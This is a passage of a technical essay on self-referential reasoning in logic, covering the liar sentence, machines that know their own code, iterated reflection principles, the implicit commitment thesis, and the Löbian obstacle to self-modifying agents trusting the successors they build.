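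1. Let L be the liar sentence, equivalent to "L is not true". Whatever its axioms are, σ proves "L or not L", since this is a law of classical logic.
2. The reasoner therefore knows "L or not L", and so this sentence is true.
3. It follows that L is true or "not L" is true. If L is true, then L is false, because of what L is equivalent to. If "not L" is true, then L is again false.
4. So L is false, which means that L is true, and therefore L holds. This is a contradiction.

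Stern presents this as a proof that the mind is not a machine, for anyone who accepts KF and classical logic. However, the proof barely depends on the variable σ. The same steps refute "everything theory 17 proves is true" for any single classical theory whose language contains L. The problem comes from KF, in which some laws of logic are not true, and Stern himself counts this against KF. He also reports that Peter Koellner used a different theory of truth and found that mechanism can be neither proved nor refuted in it.

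In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) argues that the results of Reinhardt and Carlson defeat Lucas's argument and others like it. These arguments rest on assumptions that are consistent with the mind's mathematical output being that of a machine, so they can't rule that out. Wolfgang Schwarz adds that the Gödelian argument relies on essentially the same assumption as the paradox of the knower, which is a reason to distrust it. The more practical lesson for an agent is that quantifying over theories doesn't make self-confidence safe if the agent expresses it with an unsuitable truth predicate.

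### A machine that knows its own code

The other option is to keep the code and give up known truthfulness. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed such a machine. For each number n, let A_n be the theory with these axioms:

- the axioms of PA, and those of Epistemic Arithmetic other than Kφ → φ;
- for each formula φ(x), "for every x, I know φ(x) if and only if program n lists the pair of x and ⌜φ⌝";
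- "I know A", for every axiom A.

A computer can turn n into a program f(n) that lists all the pairs for which φ(x) follows from A_n. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n lists the same pairs as f(n). For this n, the axioms that mention n are true if K means "it follows from A_n that". The remaining axioms are also true on this reading, so everything the machine knows is true. The proof needs no stages, because truthfulness isn't among the axioms.

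So we can prove that the machine is truthful, but the machine doesn't know that it is. It knows an arithmetical formula equivalent to "I know A", so Löb's argument applies to its knowledge. It knows "if I know A, then A" only for the sentences A that it already knows.

We can still use the machine's truthfulness in our own reasoning about it. Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, divides axioms into global ones, which the agent thoroughly trusts, and local ones, which are true but may not be known to the agent. We may infer "the agent knows A" from a proof of A only if the proof uses no local axioms. With truthfulness as a local axiom, the system is consistent even if K is a predicate on codes.

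### Theories that refer to one another

*Self-referential theories* extends both results to many reasoners at once. In it, Alexander (2020) considers an infinite family of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which can express what any theory in the family implies. The theories are ordered, and the order is well-founded if no sequence of theories goes down forever. Ordering them by their subscripts is well-founded because, for example, we can go down at most five times from T₅.

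For any well-founded order that a program can list, there are two families of true theories:

- In the first family, each theory states the index of every theory, including itself, and the truthfulness of the theories below it.
- In the second family, each theory states its own truthfulness and that of the theories below it. It also states the indices of the theories below it, and that every theory in the family has some index.

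A theory can therefore state both the index and the truthfulness of the theories below it. It states only one of these about itself, which is its index in the first family and its truthfulness in the second.

Well-foundedness matters for trust with known indices. Suppose T₀ contains a statement of T₁'s index and truthfulness, T₁ contains one for T₂, and so on forever. Alexander shows this is impossible if the theories also contain some basic facts about computable ordinals, the ordinals that a program can represent.

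The proof compares how large an ordinal each theory can prove to exist. T₁ can prove of certain programs that they represent ordinals. T₀ can specify T₁ by its index, so it can construct a program that runs through all of these. T₀ also proves that whatever T₁ proves is true, so it can prove that these programs represent ordinals and that there is a larger ordinal beyond them all. The limit for T₀ is therefore larger than the limit for T₁, which is larger than the limit for T₂, and so on. These limits would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist.

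If the theories contain no facts about ordinals, both families exist for some orders that are not well-founded. Alexander proves this without producing an example, by showing that otherwise one could define well-foundedness using only arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, which is impossible. The result seems to be little help to a reasoner with ordinary mathematics, since it would also have the basic facts about ordinals.

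### What this costs an agent that can read its source code

An agent that runs on a computer can often open the file that contains its program. Suppose M is a machine like Carlson's, which knows that it is truthful and that it is some program, and it opens file n. M can safely study n, run it, and prove that n has proved a certain sentence. But if M adds the axiom "I am n", its theory changes, so n no longer lists everything M knows, and the axiom is false. If M's designer used the recursion theorem to find a program that takes the new axiom into account, M would know both its code and its truthfulness, and by Reinhardt's proof it would be inconsistent.

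M may be able to learn which program it used to be. Alexander's second family suggests a way to do this, by placing M's old theory below its new one. The new theory would state the old one's index and that both theories are truthful. However, M couldn't know exactly how it had changed, because if it knew that its new theory was the old one plus certain axioms, it could compute its present index. An agent that keeps a complete record of its updates would know how it had changed, so it couldn't use this arrangement.

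The cost also shows up in Weaver's original example, where M builds an assistant that uses M's own theory. Suppose that M knows the assistant as program n, and the assistant reports a proof of the licensing sentence A₀. To conclude A₀ without checking the proof, M needs two premises:

- If n proves A₀, then I know A₀.
- If I know A₀, then A₀.

In general, neither machine can infer A₀ from the report. Carlson's machine has the second premise but can't have the first for every sentence, because that is the half of line 1 that leads to the contradiction. Alexander's machine has the first premise but lacks the second unless it already knows A₀.

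The machine that knows its code does have one advantage over Carlson's machine, because its designer can broaden its licence so that "I know A₀" permits whatever A₀ permits. It can then act on the assistant's report. The designer can justify the broader licence by proving from outside that the machine is truthful. The same licence doesn't help Carlson's machine, which can't recognise the assistant's proof as one of its own.

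## What happens when a reasoner accepts its own soundness again and again?

A reasoner that trusts PA can add reflection for PA to its axioms, then add reflection for the resulting theory, and so on without end. How far can it take this, and how much does it learn?

### Stages beyond the finite ones

Let T₀ be PA, and let each T_{n+1} be T_n plus reflection for T_n. If PA is sound, so are all of these theories. Let T_ω be the theory that combines their axioms. A proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some T_n, and T_ω is sound too. But T_ω can't prove its own consistency. A reasoner that trusts T_ω can add reflection for it, which gives T_{ω+1}, and then repeat the process.

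The subscripts are ordinals. An ordinal measures the length of a well-ordering, which is a linear order with no infinite descending sequence. We can produce some small infinite ordinals by rearranging the ordinary numbers:

- 0, 1, 2, 3, … has length ω.
- 1, 2, 3, …, 0 has length ω+1, because 0 comes after all the others.
- 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, … has length ω·2.

For each of these orders, a program can decide which of two numbers comes first. The program's code can serve as a notation for the ordinal, so arithmetic can express statements about ordinals even though its variables range only over natural numbers.

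The finite stages don't need a variable over theories. Program 17 lists PA's axioms, so r(17) is an index of T₁ and r(r(17)) is an index of T₂. But we can't reach an index of T_ω by applying r repeatedly. We need a program that runs through every n and lists the axioms of each T_n. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, gives a definition for the version that adds consistency statements. For reflection, it becomes:

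The axioms of stage a are the axioms of PA together with all instances of reflection for every earlier stage.

The variable b ranges over stages, and each stage is a theory, so anyone who says "and continue in this way" is already quantifying over theories. The definition also refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows.

### Turing's theorem

Alan Turing studied these sequences in 1939. He proved that for every true Π1 sentence, some notation for ω+1 gives a stage that proves it, even if each stage adds only a consistency statement. This seems to show that a reasoner could prove Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true, just by accepting its own consistency ω+1 times.

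The proof shows otherwise. Let q be a program that lists the axioms of T_ω the way program 31 lists PA's, testing another even number against Goldbach's conjecture before listing each axiom. If a number fails, program 31 stops, but q lists 0=1. If the conjecture is true, we can use q to describe T_ω, and the next stage adds Con(q).

PA proves that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, q lists 0=1 and is inconsistent. So Con(q) implies the conjecture, and the new stage proves it. The argument doesn't use the consistency statements from the earlier stages.

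This version is slightly too simple, because a notation for ω can only list stages, and 0=1 is not a stage. But the recursion theorem lets us write q so that it can use its own code. When a number fails, q can list stage ω+1 as if it came before stage ω. Stage ω then contains the statement of its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

Turing used Stephen Kleene's notation system, in which each finite number has only one notation. The first ordinal with more than one notation is ω, so the trick first works at stage ω+1.

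A reasoner that adopts Con(q) because it trusts T_ω needs to know that q describes T_ω, which requires knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. We can also construct a program like q for a false Π1 sentence. The program then does not describe T_ω, but adding its consistency statement still "proves" the sentence. So a reasoner that accepted any notation offered to it could be led to believe any Π1 sentence.

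Turing saw this himself. In a passage that Walsh quotes, he wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". One could use the theorem to prove Fermat's last theorem, but only by assuming Fermat's last theorem when choosing the notation. He had considered measuring the depth of a theorem by the smallest ordinal needed to prove it, but by this measure no true Π1 sentence needs more than ω+1.

No single notation gives a theory that proves every true Π1 sentence. Such a theory would be consistent, so its own consistency statement would be a true Π1 sentence and the theory would have to prove it, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

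### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that iterating local reflection would eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that iterating uniform reflection does prove every such truth. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives new proofs that make it easier to see where the truths come from.

For any sentence A of arithmetic, we can construct an order L that is a well-ordering if and only if A is true. For example, let A be the twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a pair of primes above x that differ by 2. For each x, we search for such a pair and add one element to a block for each step of the search, placing later elements before earlier ones. L consists of the block for 0, followed by the block for 1, and so on.

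If every search succeeds, every block is finite and L has length ω. If the search for some x never succeeds, its block contains an infinite descending sequence, so L is not a well-ordering. PA can prove that L is a linear order without proving which case holds.

The rest of the proof has two steps:

1. Iterating uniform reflection along L, and once more at the end, gives a theory that proves induction along L. This is the principle that if a property holds of an element whenever it holds of all earlier elements, then it holds of every element.
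2. Induction along L implies A. Suppose the search for x never succeeds, and consider the property of lying outside the block for x. Every element in that block has an earlier element that is also in the block. So if all the elements before a given element lie outside the block, it does too. By induction, the block is empty, which is a contradiction.

Neither step assumes that A is true. If the twin prime conjecture is false, the final theory still proves it and is therefore unsound. As in Turing's example, a reasoner has to know that L is a well-ordering before it can rely on the result, and that amounts to knowing A.

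It may seem strange that reflection along L proves induction along L even when L is not a well-ordering. The reason is Löb's theorem. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, describe the underlying technique, which they credit to Schmerl and call reflexive induction. Suppose PA proves that for every stage a, if PA proves that all stages before a have some property, then a has it. We can then argue inside PA:

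- Suppose PA proves that every stage has the property.
- Then for each a, PA proves that all stages before a have it, so a has it.
- So if PA proves that every stage has the property, every stage has it.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every stage has the property. Nothing in the argument requires the stages to be well-ordered.

Feferman's construction gives ω^(ω^(ω+1)) as an upper bound on the ordinals needed. Pakhomov and colleagues lower this to an order of length ω^n+1 for true sentences with 2n+1 alternating quantifiers, starting with "for every". For Π1 sentences, n is 0 and the length is 2, so two rounds of reflection are enough to prove any true Π1 sentence if the order can be described in any way. Kleene's system allows less freedom in describing the order, and there their bound is ω^(n+1)+1, which matches Turing's result when n is 0.

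Feferman also proved that some paths through Kleene's notations yield every truth of arithmetic. But as Walsh explains, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

We can learn something about a theory from the number of rounds if we fix a natural notation system in advance. Lev Beklemishev measured how many rounds of consistency statements, added to a weak theory of arithmetic, it takes to capture another theory's Π1 theorems. It takes ε₀ rounds for PA and ε₀·2 for PA plus Con(PA). Turing had already suggested restricting the notations, according to *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), but logicians still have no precise definition of a natural notation.

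### Letting earlier stages justify later ones

Feferman's autonomous progressions avoid the problem without defining "natural". A reasoner may use a stage only after an earlier usable stage has proved that the order leading up to the new one is a well-ordering. That claim can't be stated directly in arithmetic, because well-ordering concerns all possible descending sequences, but a stage can prove induction along the order instead.

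This rule makes Turing's trick useless. Before the reasoner could use the stage that proves Goldbach's conjecture, an earlier stage would have to prove that q gives a genuine notation for ω, and so would have to prove the conjecture. The same is true of the order L for twin primes.

The rule also sets a limit. Suppose V combines the axioms of all the usable stages in one fixed, long order, where each stage contains all the earlier ones. V is a theory because a program can list its axioms by searching for the required proofs. Whenever a stage is usable, the next stage is also usable and proves the earlier one consistent. V therefore proves, for each usable stage, that it is consistent.

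But if V is consistent, it can't prove that every usable stage is consistent. Any proof of 0=1 in V would already be a proof in some usable stage, so that general statement implies Con(V). Similarly, PA proves that each of its finite parts is consistent but, if PA is consistent, it can't prove that they all are. The reasoner can justify each stage it reaches, but not the rule it uses to reach them. Someone who trusts the rule on other grounds can add Con(V) as an axiom and prove more.

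Feferman used autonomous progressions to study how much mathematics is implicit in accepting the natural numbers. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* recounts that this was his account of predicative mathematics, and that he later tried to simplify it using a notion of truth.

### Endless descending sequences

In the sequences so far, each theory proves that the ones before it are trustworthy. We can also ask whether an infinite sequence can go the other way, with T₀ proving that T₁ is trustworthy, T₁ proving that T₂ is, and so on. The question matters for agents whose successors build successors of their own.

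Pakhomov and Walsh show that the answer depends on what each theory proves about the next. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that…", followed by a condition that can be checked mechanically. A Π3 sentence adds "for every z" before the condition. A Π¹₁ sentence has the form "every set of numbers has property P", where P can be expressed in arithmetic. A theory is Π3-sound if all the Π3 sentences it proves are true, and similarly for the other classes.

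| What each theory proves about the next | Can the sequence go on forever? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, but not if basic arithmetic proves that each theory does this |
| It is Π2-sound | Yes |
| It is Π3-sound | Not if a program can list the sequence |
| It is Π¹₁-sound | No |

In each row, the theories themselves have the property in question. The theories in the last row extend ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same sentences of arithmetic as PA. Harvey Friedman, Smorynski and Solovay independently found the sequences for consistency.

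The proof for Π3-soundness illustrates how Gödel's theorem rules out such sequences. Let D be the sentence "some program lists an endless sequence of theories in which the first is Π3-sound and each proves that the next is Π3-sound". Suppose D is true, and let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a sequence.

1. Let E be the sentence "from T₁ onwards, each theory proves that the next is Π3-sound". E is true, and it is a Π2 sentence because it says that for every position in the sequence there is a certain proof.
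2. A Π3-sound theory can't refute a true Π2 sentence, so T₀ plus E is consistent.
3. T₀ proves that T₁ is Π3-sound. Together with E, this implies D, because we can drop T₀ and start the sequence at T₁.
4. So D is consistent with basic arithmetic.

Basic arithmetic plus D can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory is therefore inconsistent, and so D is false.

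If T₀ is merely consistent, step 2 fails. A consistent theory can refute a true Π2 sentence, so T₀ can vouch for T₁ while proving that some later theory doesn't vouch for the next. But if basic arithmetic proves that each theory vouches for the next, T₀ can't refute this without being inconsistent, because it contains basic arithmetic. The sequences in the first row are therefore impossible in that case.

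In the sequence for Π2-soundness, the nth theory is basic arithmetic plus an axiom that some number p codes a proof in IΣ₂ that a program halts when it doesn't, and that Π2 reflection can be iterated p−n times. Each theory has one more round of reflection than the next, so it can prove that the next is Π2-sound. IΣ₂ is sound, so there is really no such p, and every theory in the sequence has a false axiom. In any model of these theories, p is larger than every ordinary number, so subtracting 1, 2, 3 and so on never reaches zero.

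Because no endless sequence exists for Π¹₁-soundness, Pakhomov and Walsh can assign each Π¹₁-sound theory that extends ACA₀ an ordinal, its reflection rank. Iterating Π¹₁ reflection α times from ACA₀ gives a theory of rank α. The choice of notation for α does not affect the rank, though a contrived notation may still add an extra truth of arithmetic to the theory.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

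So far we have assumed that a reasoner that accepts T should also accept reflection for T. Philosophers call this the implicit commitment thesis. It would be odd, for example, to believe all of PA's axioms while doubting that PA is consistent. Feferman argued that Gödel's theorems point to a series of ever stronger theories, which make explicit what someone already assumes in accepting the first.

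Defending the thesis with CT's proof that PA is sound doesn't show that accepting PA alone commits someone to the reflection principles. Anyone who argues this way has already accepted CT, a theory of truth that itself proves those principles.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) gives an argument that doesn't use the notion of truth. Brauer defines mathematical certainty as having no mathematical grounds for doubt. His example is Robinson arithmetic, since it is hard to think of a mathematical reason to doubt its axioms. Suppose you are certain of the axioms of S but doubt "if S proves A, then A". You must then have in mind some plausible scenario in which S proves A but A fails. Since A follows from the axioms, one of them must fail in that scenario too. But you are certain of the axioms, so there is no such scenario.

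The argument depends on certainty. If we replace certainty with ordinary justification, we have to assume that someone who is justified in believing the axioms is also justified in believing everything they imply. No one could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because they would then be justified in believing 0=1 too. But M's designer could have good reason to believe a theory after years of careful testing, even if it contains a contradiction nobody has found. The argument also doesn't cover M's gauge readings, which are not mathematically certain.

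Another defence appeals to entitlement, which is permission to believe something without first justifying it. Anyone who does mathematics in S has to presuppose that S is consistent, since otherwise S would prove everything. On this view, people are entitled to believe what their inquiry presupposes. Brauer attributes to Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh the view that we are entitled to reflection principles. This defence applies to more theories than Brauer's own argument, but supports a weaker conclusion. He also points out that an inconsistent theory can be reliable in practice if every proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to find.

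Walter Dean objected in 2014 that some views about the foundations of mathematics justify a theory and nothing stronger. Someone who holds such a view can accept the theory and reasonably withhold reflection. He gave two examples:

- William Tait's finitist thinks of numbers as finite sequences and accepts only functions that one can construct step by step. Tait argues that this justifies exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic.
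- Daniel Isaacson holds that PA contains exactly the truths that we can grasp by understanding the structure of the natural numbers alone, as Dopico (2024) explains. To see that Con(PA) is true, we also need to understand what a proof in PA is.

Brauer replies that Tait's finitist never accepts primitive recursive arithmetic as a whole. The finitist accepts each axiom when it comes up, but has no general concept of a function and so can't understand the description that covers all the axioms. Brauer's thesis applies only when someone accepts a theory under a description that they understand. This seems right. Accepting every item on a list is different from accepting a general statement about the list.

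Isaacson's view is a harder case. Brauer concedes that a creature could understand numbers well enough to accept PA without having the concept of a proof, and that such a creature would have no commitment to reflection. He therefore restricts the thesis to reasoners that have that concept. M probably qualifies, since it has a provability predicate and can use it. Dean's example then shows only that the reasons for accepting Con(PA) go beyond an understanding of numbers, not that someone who also understands proof can reasonably decline to accept it.

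Nicolai and Piazza take a middle position. They divide the commitment into a fixed part, which they call the semantic core, and a variable part that depends on why someone accepts the theory. Reflection principles may or may not belong to the variable part.

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai take a more formal approach in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*. They don't define commitment, but assume two things about it:

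- **Invariance.** If a weak theory of arithmetic can verify that every proof in S converts efficiently into a proof in S′ of the same sentence, then S′ carries all the commitments of S.
- **Reflection.** If the weak theory proves that A(n̄) is an axiom of S for every n, then S carries a commitment to "for every n, A(n)".

Invariance holds even if a theory's commitments are just its own theorems, and the reflection assumption by itself adds no new theorems to theories like PA, whose axioms are all instances of fixed patterns. Together, however, the two assumptions imply uniform reflection. For any particular y and n, S proves "if y codes a proof in S of A(n̄), then A(n̄)", because S can check whether y codes such a proof. Let S′ be S with all of these sentences added as axioms. By the reflection assumption, S′ is committed to uniform reflection for A, which is the general statement "for every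 y and n, if y codes a proof in S of A(n̄), then A(n)". Since S already proves the added axioms, invariance implies that S has this commitment too.

The proof is short, but a sceptic about the thesis can object that its assumptions together allow a reasoner to turn a series of theorems into axioms and then generalise over them. Weaver's machine could not take this step when it had proved that S proves A(n̄) for every n. Łełyk and Nicolai have shown what a sceptic has to reject, but a sceptic who already rejects the step for the machine has no new reason to accept it here.

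Iterating commitment along notations for ordinals justifies iterating uniform reflection. But Turing's example shows that this can't work for every notation. Someone who accepts PA is not committed to Goldbach's conjecture just because some notation for ω+1 would yield it. They would first have to recognise the notation as correct.

The thesis also has to allow for complete theories and unsound ones. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, settles every sentence in its language, so accepting it can't commit anyone to further sentences in that language. Anyone who believes the axioms of the unsound theory U and then accepts reflection for U ends up with a contradiction. A defender of the thesis can reply that believing U was a mistake and that accepting reflection revealed the mistake. But a reasoner that uses U only for its Π1 theorems accepts Con(U) without believing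 U's axioms, so it has no reason to accept the rest of U's reflection principles.

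## How can an agent trust the successors it builds?

In the series of theories that starts from PA and adds reflection at every stage, each theory proves reflection for the ones before it. An agent that uses one of these theories can vouch only for successors whose theories come earlier in the series, so each generation moves back toward PA. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if each generation can approve another of the same design.

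### The Löbian obstacle

The agent in the draft has a goal G, such as "the tank never bursts", and reasons in a theory T. It may take an action b only if it has proved b → G, meaning "if I take b, the tank never bursts". If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which we assume is harmless. One available action is to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in T.

The agent can read the successor's source code and prove that the successor takes b only if T proves b → G. To conclude that the tank will be safe, it also needs

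Prov_T(⌜b → G⌝) → (b → G)

for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if it already proves b → G. So the agent can rely on the successor's proofs only for actions it could have proved safe itself. It can't even approve an exact copy of itself on a faster computer, although the copy would be just as reliable.

The following more generous rule does not get around this, because it allows every action. Let S(b) be equivalent to "b → G, or T proves S(b)", and allow any action b for which the agent proves S(b). The rule is meant to accept a proof of safety, a proof that there is such a proof, and so on. T proves "if T proves S(b), then S(b)" directly from the definition of S. By Löb's theorem, T then proves S(b) for every b.

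### Three generations with weaker and weaker theories

The naive remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory, such as the previous one in the series PA, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each theory adds uniform reflection to the one before. An agent that reasons in T₂ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. The PA agent can't approve another PA agent, only a weaker one, such as an agent that uses just the first thousand axioms of PA.

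The third agent is also worse at its job. In the hydra game, Hercules fights a tree-shaped monster whose heads are the tips of its branches. When he cuts off a head, the hydra grows new copies of part of the tree, but he eventually wins whatever order he cuts the heads in. For each number h, PA proves that he beats every hydra of height h, but it can't prove that he beats every hydra. T₁ can, because it has uniform reflection for PA.

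Suppose a controller plays this game, starting from any hydra a user enters, and shuts off a pump when the game ends. The first two agents can prove that the pump will always shut off. The third can't, so it would refuse to switch the controller on if a tank's safety depended on the pump shutting off.

Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the problem. An agent that reasons in T_ω, which combines all the finite stages, can approve a successor that uses any T_n, but it has to choose a particular n, and that choice limits how many generations can follow. Larger ordinals don't help, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

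Some software uses this remedy anyway. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a rule that lets the theorem prover Nuprl infer A from a proof that A is provable. Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels.

### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory, T_κ. This is PA plus a constant κ, which stands for a number that the axioms don't determine. For each formula A(x), T_κ has the axiom

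κ > 0 → ∀x ( Prov_{T_κ}(⌜A(x̄)⌝) → A(x)[κ−1] )

where A(x)[κ−1] is A(x) with κ−1 in place of κ. The provability predicate covers proofs that use these same axioms, which the recursion theorem makes possible. For sentences that don't mention κ, the axiom is ordinary reflection with the condition κ > 0.

That condition keeps Löb's theorem from making the theory inconsistent. If A is 0=1, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent". T_κ therefore can't prove κ > 0 unless it is inconsistent.

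To show that it is consistent, we prove by induction that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails.
2. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n+1, and suppose T_κ proves A(x̄). By step 2, A(x) is true when κ is n. But this is just A(x)[κ−1] when κ is n+1, so the new axioms are true again.

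It follows that T_κ is consistent and that all its theorems that don't mention κ are true.

To use this theory, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Suppose that at time t, the agent may act only if it has proved that the tank will stay intact for κ steps, from t to t+κ−1. It considers building a successor that will follow the same rule at time t+1, and it reasons as follows:

1. If κ is 0, the goal covers no steps, so there is nothing to prove.
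2. If κ > 0, the successor takes an action b only if T_κ proves that, given b, the tank will stay intact for κ steps from t+1.
3. By the axiom, given b, the tank will stay intact for κ−1 steps from t+1.
4. Building the successor does no damage at time t, so the tank will stay intact for κ steps from t.

The agent has proved what its rule requires, so it may build the successor. Trusting the successor's proof uses up one step in line 3, but the successor also starts one step later, so the two cancel. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no generation has a weaker theory than the one before.

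We can see from outside that the tank will stay intact forever, because the agent's conclusion is true for every value of κ. The agent itself can prove only that the tank will last for κ steps, and κ doesn't correspond to anything it could measure. Since κ is a number, the agent expects its guarantee to end at some point, although it never does.

This false expectation doesn't affect what the agent does if its goal covers only κ steps, because the agent never discovers that κ has run out. But it matters for an agent that compares plans by their long-term value, because if only the first κ steps count and κ could be 0, the agent can prove very little about how good any plan is.

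Vanessa Kosoy proposed a variant that removes the time limit from the goal. The agent has a box that answers the question "is κ greater than n?" for any n the agent chooses. Once the box has answered yes for some n, the agent may act on a proof that the action achieves the goal if κ is greater than n. The box in fact always answers yes, but κ is still a number according to the agent's theory, so the agent remains certain that the box will eventually answer no and that the chain of similar successors will end.

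Kosoy then tried to correct this expectation by letting κ stand for an ordinal. An agent that had verified κ is at least ω would know that the chain never ends. If it had verified that κ is at least ω·2, it would also know that all its successors will know this. However, the proof mistakenly replaces κ with κ−1, which isn't possible for an ordinal like ω that has no immediate predecessor. Kosoy withdrew the ordinal version, but the error doesn't affect the version with ordinary numbers.

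### An endless series of theories

Herreshoff's construction keeps the goal the same and gives each generation a different theory. The agents reason in D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, and each agent trusts the theory its successor uses.

The obvious approach, in which each agent's theory asserts the soundness of its successor's theory, fails because the theories are inconsistent. Let each D_n be PA plus uniform reflection for D_{n+1}, and let J be the sentence "every D_n is inconsistent". If PA proves J, then each D_n proves that D_{n+1} is inconsistent. But D_n also proves that D_{n+1} is consistent, so D_n is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves J, then J". By Löb's theorem, PA proves J, so every D_n is inconsistent.

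Herreshoff avoided this by attaching a condition to each act of trust. Let C(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in ZFC". For each formula A(x), D_n now has the axiom

C(n) → ∀x ( Prov_{D_{n+1}}(⌜A(x̄)⌝) → A(x) )

If ZFC is consistent, each C(n) is true, and D_n can prove C(n) by checking the single number n. D_n therefore proves reflection for D_{n+1}. But PA can't prove that this works for every n, since it would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, so the argument for J no longer works.

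We can show that D₀ is consistent by reasoning in CT, the theory of truth for arithmetic:

1. Suppose D₀ proves 0=1. Then at least one of its axioms is false.
2. The axioms of PA are true, so the false one must be a trust axiom. Its condition C(0) is therefore true, and D₁ proves something false.
3. D₁ must then have a false axiom too, so C(1) is true and D₂ proves something false.
4. By induction, C(n) is true for every n, which means that ZFC is consistent.

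CT therefore proves "if D₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If D₀ were inconsistent, the derivation of a contradiction could be checked in CT, so CT would prove that ZFC is consistent. But ZFC proves every arithmetical theorem of CT, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

Each D_n trusts a theory that contains PA, so no generation in this series falls below a fixed standard. Every agent can therefore prove that the pump connected to the hydra game will shut off, but it can also prove that ZFC is inconsistent.

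To see why, let R_n be D_n's trust axiom for the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent", and let J′ be "for every n, if R_n, then ZFC is inconsistent". PA can argue as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves J′. Since R_{n+1} is an axiom of D_{n+1}, D_{n+1} proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
2. Suppose that R_n is true and ZFC is consistent. Then C(n) is true, so by R_n, whatever D_{n+1} proves about the inconsistency of ZFC is true. By step 1, ZFC is inconsistent, which is a contradiction.
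3. So if R_n is true, ZFC is inconsistent. This holds for every n, and that is J′.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves J′. Each D_n has R_n as an axiom, so it proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

The agents' false expectation is now a false theorem of arithmetic. They believe that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, and that the condition for trust fails at that number. The choice of ZFC is also arbitrary, since any true Π1 sentence that CT can't prove would work in place of ZFC's consistency. D_n is still consistent, so an agent can rely on D_n's Π1 theorems, but not on its proofs that something will eventually happen.

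### The procrastination paradox

Suppose the goal is that someone presses a button, and it makes no difference when. At each time t, an agent that reasons in D_t searches for a proof that the button will be pressed after t. If it finds one within a fixed time limit, it leaves the button to its successor, and otherwise it presses the button itself. D_t can prove the following:

1. The agent at t+1 either presses the button or leaves it.
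2. If it presses the button, the button is pressed after t.
3. If it leaves the button, D_{t+1} proves that the button will be pressed after t+1. D_{t+1} is sound, so this is true.
4. Either way, the button is pressed after t.

If the time limits are long enough, every agent finds this proof and leaves the button to its successor, so no agent ever presses it. D_t is consistent, but it is unsound because it proves a false sentence. In any model of D_t, the button is pressed at a time larger than every ordinary number.

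*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so none of them can be true of the ordinary numbers. This agrees with Pakhomov and Walsh's result that no program can list such a series of sound theories.

An agent that uses T_κ doesn't procrastinate, because it has to prove that someone will press the button within κ steps. It can't rule out that κ is 0, so it presses the button immediately, even if waiting a day would be better. A version of T_κ with ordinals can allow some delay. An agent that starts with ω has to choose a finite number as its deadline. It can put off choosing, but the chain of deadlines is still finite.

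Kosoy's agent with the box can procrastinate because its goal has no deadline. She suggested restricting such agents to goals whose failure always shows up at some finite time. "The valve stays closed" is such a goal, because it fails at the moment the valve opens. The restriction rules out "someone eventually presses the button", since at any given moment someone might still press it later.

For agents that maximise utility, the corresponding restriction is that the distant future must matter less and less. Leaving the button to a successor then lowers utility, and no agent gains by doing it forever. But this excludes some goals that people seem to have. Someone might think that a flourishing civilisation that lasts forever is much better than one that eventually dies out, however long that takes.

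### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version must keep the original replacement mechanism, designers can verify the mechanism's proof checker and a reflection principle once. If a new version may change the mechanism, they need a reflection principle that works repeatedly.

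Their solution is model polymorphism, which uses assumptions about very large sets. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. A set this large can provide a model of HOL, the logic of their theorem prover. Let L(t) be roughly the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last.

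Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The original system installs v only if it has a proof in HOL of

for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle then gives

for every t, if L(t+1), then Safe(t, v).

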